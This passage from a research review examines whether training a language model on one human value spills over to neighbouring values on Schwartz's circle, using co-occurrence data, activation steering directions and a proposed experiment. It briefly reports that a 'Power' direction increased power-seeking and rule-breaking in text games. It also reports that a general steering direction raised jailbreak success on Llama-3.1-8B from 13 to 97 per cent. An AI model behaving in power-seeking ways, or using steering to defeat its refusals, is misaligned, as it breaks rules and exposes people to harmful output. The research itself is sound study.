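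Yeste and Rosso indirectly tested whether values that occur together follow Schwartz's circle. Using Touché24-ValueEval, a related collection of 74,231 labelled sentences, they trained a classifier to detect the 19 refined values, then adjusted its output to favour pairs of neighbouring values and discourage opposing ones. This reduced their measure of how badly the errors fitted the circle from 0.563 to 0.548. When they based the adjustment on which values actually occurred together in the training sentences, the measure stayed at 0.563, as it did with a random circle.

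This suggests that co-occurrence in text doesn't closely match the circle, but the evidence is weak. The circle defines the error measure, which gives the circle-based adjustment an advantage. There was also little co-occurrence to learn from, since only 2,640 training sentences had more than one value, or roughly 15 for each of the 171 possible pairs.

Everyday conversations follow the circle more clearly. In *Value Faces*, a language model rated the ten values in 5,869 stretches of conversation from 18 people's chat logs, from 1 (the person rejects the value) to 5 (strongly expresses it). The table shows the average correlation between two values' ratings, adjusted for differences between people in their overall ratings.

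| Steps apart on the circle | Average correlation |
|---|---|
| 1 (neighbouring) | 0.26 |
| 2 | 0.09 |
| 3 | 0.03 |
| 4 | −0.10 |
| 5 (opposing) | −0.17 |

Without this adjustment, the correlation was 0.61 for Tradition and Conformity and 0.50 for Self-direction and Stimulation. A correlation of 0.50 means that conversations one standard deviation above average on Stimulation tend to be about half a standard deviation above average on Self-direction, so a model trained on them would learn both values. For a typical pair of neighbouring values, the increase would be about a quarter of a standard deviation, so the texts alone could produce a weak version of Schwartz's circle.

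Some of this pattern may come from the rating model, which can confuse neighbouring values. Its instructions also described it as a specialist in Schwartz's theory, so it may have rated conversations as the theory predicts. The results for Tradition and Universalism are the least certain, because the model found evidence about them in only roughly a fifth of the conversations.

Machine-written texts, which many of the training studies use, may mix values even more. Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Value-Rich, Differently Organized*, compared human debates on 60 topics with debates that five AI systems produced on the same topics. The AI debates usually expressed as many of the ten values as the human ones or more, and individual turns spread their appeals more widely. To measure the spread, the researchers used entropy:

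H = −Σ p(v) × log p(v)

Here p(v) is the share of a turn's appeals that belongs to value v. The result is 0 if the whole turn appeals to one value, 0.69 if it is split evenly between two, and 2.30 if it is split evenly among all ten. The systems were writing ordinary debates, so a prompt that asks for a single value might produce more focused text, but researchers can't assume that generated examples are free of other values.

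Hunter and colleagues provide the best evidence that mixed texts are not the whole explanation. They screened their training answers for unintended traits, but the other traits still changed. Screening can miss subtle cues, but it should have weakened the effect of any obvious mixture.

### Shared directions inside the model

Each layer of a language model represents every word or word fragment in a text as a long list of numbers, called activations. Researchers can find a direction for Benevolence by averaging the activations for replies that express it and subtracting the average for replies that don't. If the directions for Benevolence and Universalism are similar, moving the activations along one also moves them along the other.

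In *Dual Mechanisms of Value Expression*, Han, Lim and colleagues (2026) calculated such directions from replies to 26,334 real user queries. Models answered with and without a prompt to prioritize a value, and GPT-4o-mini sorted the replies by whether they expressed it. This gave two directions for each of the ten values, one from prompted replies and one from unprompted replies.

Adding these directions to a model's activations changes its answers. In Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the unprompted direction raised the target value's PVQ score by an average of 1.9 points, and the prompted direction raised it by 2.4. In the MACHIAVELLI text games, the Power directions also increased power-seeking and rule-breaking, while the Benevolence directions reduced both.

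Han and colleagues then extracted what the two directions for each value had in common and found the two-dimensional map that best preserved the differences among the ten results. The map captured 72.5 per cent of the variation. Ten unrelated directions of equal length would give only about 22 per cent, so the values share some structure.

A flat map needn't resemble Schwartz's circle, so Han and colleagues compared the two. For the four higher-order groups, the match accounted for about 60 to 70 per cent of the variation in position. The ten separate values also matched better than random arrangements did. But the 72.5 per cent figure comes from one layer of one model.

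Abootorabi and colleagues tested the circle in more detail, with 20 values and several ways of finding a direction. They compared the similarity of every pair of directions with the similarity that the circle predicts:

predicted similarity = cos(18° × number of steps apart)

They then calculated the rank correlation between the two sets of 190 numbers. The table gives this correlation for Qwen3.5-9B under three conditions. The last column shows how much each method increased the share of test questions on which the base model chose the answer expressing the target value.

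| How the direction was found | Base model | Base model, more single-value texts | Instruction-tuned model | Gain in target, percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average activations, no steering | 0.22 | 0.12 | 0.13 | – |
| Difference between averages | 0.46 | 0.32 | 0.24 | 11.7 |
| Difference between averages, using simpler features extracted from the activations | 0.51 | 0.31 | 0.33 | 10.0 |
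| Training to make the right answer more likely | 0.11 | 0.07 | 0.06 | 9.6 |
| Training with an objective similar to DPO | 0.12 | 0.01 | −0.01 | 8.9 |

Even in the best result, 0.51, the circle accounts for only about a quarter of the variation in how the pairs rank. The model's values are arranged somewhat like human values, but with many exceptions.

Texts that express more than one value could also create some of this similarity. If most replies that express Benevolence also express Universalism, their average activations will be alike even if the model represents the two values separately. To check this, Abootorabi and colleagues repeated the analysis with as many single-value examples as they could find, which made up about half of the new set. The two best correlations fell from 0.46 and 0.51 to 0.32 and 0.31. A fresh sample of ordinary examples gave 0.44 and 0.45, so changing the sample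 can't explain most of the drop.

Abootorabi and colleagues note that the correlation for the unsteered activations also fell, and attribute the change partly to the different mix of examples. We would also expect a drop if texts with several labels had created part of the structure. The remaining correlations are well above chance, but half the examples still had several labels, so using only single-label examples might lower them further.

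Schwartz's circle may not describe how a model's values are connected. *Are the Values of LLMs Structurally Aligned with Humans?* (2025) inferred which values influence which from the questionnaire answers of models in different roles and from small changes to the models' internal features. As Abootorabi and colleagues summarize it, the resulting networks differed from the human ones, but using them to guide steering reduced side effects. A model's values can therefore have stable connections that differ from those in people.

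Some shared directions may have little to do with values. Han and colleagues subtracted each value's unprompted direction from its prompted one and found that the ten differences were similar. Adding the average difference to Llama-3.1-8B's activations raised the success rate of attempts to obtain harmful answers from 13 to 97 per cent on one benchmark, so this average seems to represent following instructions in general. If fine-tuning strengthens a direction like this, many value scores could change together for reasons unrelated to Schwartz's circle.

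### Why training may not follow these directions

Even if Benevolence and Universalism have similar directions, training can raise one without the other. Suppose a model's activations are just two numbers, and a value's score is found by multiplying each activation by the matching number in the value's direction and adding the results. Suppose also that the direction is (1, 0) for Benevolence and (0.8, 0.6) for Universalism. Adding (1, 0) to the activations raises Benevolence by 1 and Universalism by 0.8. Adding (1, −1.33) also raises Benevolence by 1 but leaves Universalism almost unchanged, because 0.8 × 1 − 0.6 × 1.33 is about zero. Training that rewards only Benevolence would reward both changes equally.

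Fine-tuning also changes weights instead of adding a fixed direction to the activations. For a small step of the simplest kind of training, the effect on Universalism is approximately

change in Universalism ≈ step size × (g · u)

The vector g is the change in weights that most improves the model's performance on the Benevolence examples, and u is the change that would most raise its Universalism score. Their dot product, g · u, measures how much the two changes point in the same direction. The two values can have similar activations even if g · u is close to zero.

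The formula may also help explain why Hunter and colleagues found that effects were more symmetrical with reinforcement learning than with fine-tuning on examples (SFT). If training directly raises the Benevolence score, g is the change in weights that most raises that score, and swapping Benevolence and Universalism gives the same product. SFT instead makes particular texts more likely, so training on Benevolence can affect Universalism quite differently from how training on Universalism affects Benevolence.

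The last two rows of the table above are the clearest evidence against assuming that training follows the circle. The trained directions worked nearly as well on the target values but had almost no relation to the circle. Abootorabi and colleagues explain that such training can settle on any direction that produces the right answer, whether or not the model normally uses it to represent the value.

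In Llama-3.1-8B, the trained directions tended to affect distant values more than close ones, the reverse of what the circle predicts. But the Llama comparison is less fair, because the trained directions raised the target value by only 6 to 8 percentage points, while the three directions based on simple averages raised it by about 18 to 20.

Internal directions can still help explain the effects of weight training. In Liu and colleagues' DPO experiments, the similarity between two values' internal signals accounted for about 20 per cent of the variation in how training on one affected the other. This supports the idea of shared directions, but the values came from Anthropic's constitution, so the result doesn't show that those directions form Schwartz's circle.

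### What the model learned earlier

Bhatia and colleagues studied how models' expressed positions on political issues change during training. SFT largely established these positions, and later preference training changed them little. If the same is true of Schwartz's values, a set of Benevolence examples might have a large effect when used in SFT but a small one when used afterwards as preference pairs.

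Other results fit this account, though none tests it directly. Nie and colleagues changed models' judgments much more with SFT on survey answers than with DPO on the same statements. Liu and colleagues raised their target values consistently with DPO, but they had first removed examples of those values from the instruction-tuning data. The models may therefore have had fewer learned habits for DPO to overcome.

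Another reason preference training changes values little may be that the two responses in an ordinary preference pair often differ in accuracy or style but hardly at all in values. Pairs that set Benevolence against Achievement, like those of Poole and Jahanbakhsh, give the model much more information about values. So the small effect of ordinary preference training doesn't mean that DPO on a single value will have a small effect too.

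Earlier training may affect the internal directions too. In the table above, the best correlation with the circle fell from 0.51 in the base model to 0.33 in the instruction-tuned one. Using simple differences between averages, Abootorabi and colleagues found that the correlation also increased with model size, from 0.25 in the 0.8-billion-parameter version of Qwen3.5 to 0.46 in the 9-billion-parameter version.

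If spillover follows these directions, it should resemble Schwartz's circle more in large base models than in small or instruction-tuned ones. No published study appears to have tested this. Instruction tuning seems to weaken the pattern, though the comparison comes from a single pair of models. It doesn't seem to remove the pattern, since Han and colleagues found a recognizable map of values in an instruction-tuned model.

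Two models could also learn the same thing from the same texts and still show different changes in their scores, because values that a model already rates near the top of the scale have little room to rise.

For these reasons, predicting value shifts accurately probably requires information about the model as well as a description of the training data. In Hunter and colleagues' study, the effects of fine-tuning in two of the models were much closer to each other than to human correlations or Claude's forecasts.

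Researchers could make a useful first forecast by counting how often each value appears in the training texts. If 5 per cent of the control texts express Universalism, they would forecast a rise in Universalism when 20 per cent of the Benevolence texts also express it, and a fall when only 2 per cent do. They could then check whether adding information about the model's internal directions or its training stage makes the forecast more accurate.

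### An experiment to separate the explanations

A researcher could separate the effect of the texts from the effect of connections inside the model by training copies of the model on three sets of texts with the same topics, lengths and formats. One set would express only Benevolence, another both Benevolence and Universalism, and a control set neither.

Suppose the raw Universalism score rises by 0.1 after training on the control texts, by 0.3 after the Benevolence texts and by 0.6 after the mixed texts. The first 0.1 would be a general effect of training. The next 0.2 would be spillover from Benevolence, since the Benevolence texts don't directly teach Universalism, and the last 0.3 would come from the Universalism in the mixed texts. If mixed texts were the only cause of spillover, the Benevolence texts would raise the score by only 0.1, as the control texts do.

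The researcher could repeat the experiment with each of the ten values as the target and report whether each of the other nine rose or fell. Before training, they would measure how similar the values' internal directions are in each model. If these directions influence how training on one value changes the others, a model's own measurements should predict those changes better than another model's measurements. Running the experiment on a base model, the same model after supervised fine-tuning (SFT), and the finished version would show how much the results depend on the training stage.

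Finding suitable texts would be the hardest part. Abootorabi and colleagues wanted 200 single-value examples for each of their 20 values but couldn't find enough for some. Yeste and Rosso's sentences look more promising, since about 33,600 of them are labeled with exactly one of the 19 values. But Hedonism has only about 600 sentences in all, and Humility fewer than 200. Some of the labeled sentences also describe something preventing a value rather than someone achieving it, so the researcher would have to remove those.

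Automatic screening couldn't guarantee that a text expresses only one value. On a scale where 1 means perfect detection, Yeste and Rosso's best classifiers scored about 0.30 on average across the 19 values, and a prompted 72-billion-parameter Qwen model scored 0.24. People would need to check the final texts for all ten values, because the effect of a missed appeal to Universalism would look exactly like spillover from Benevolence.
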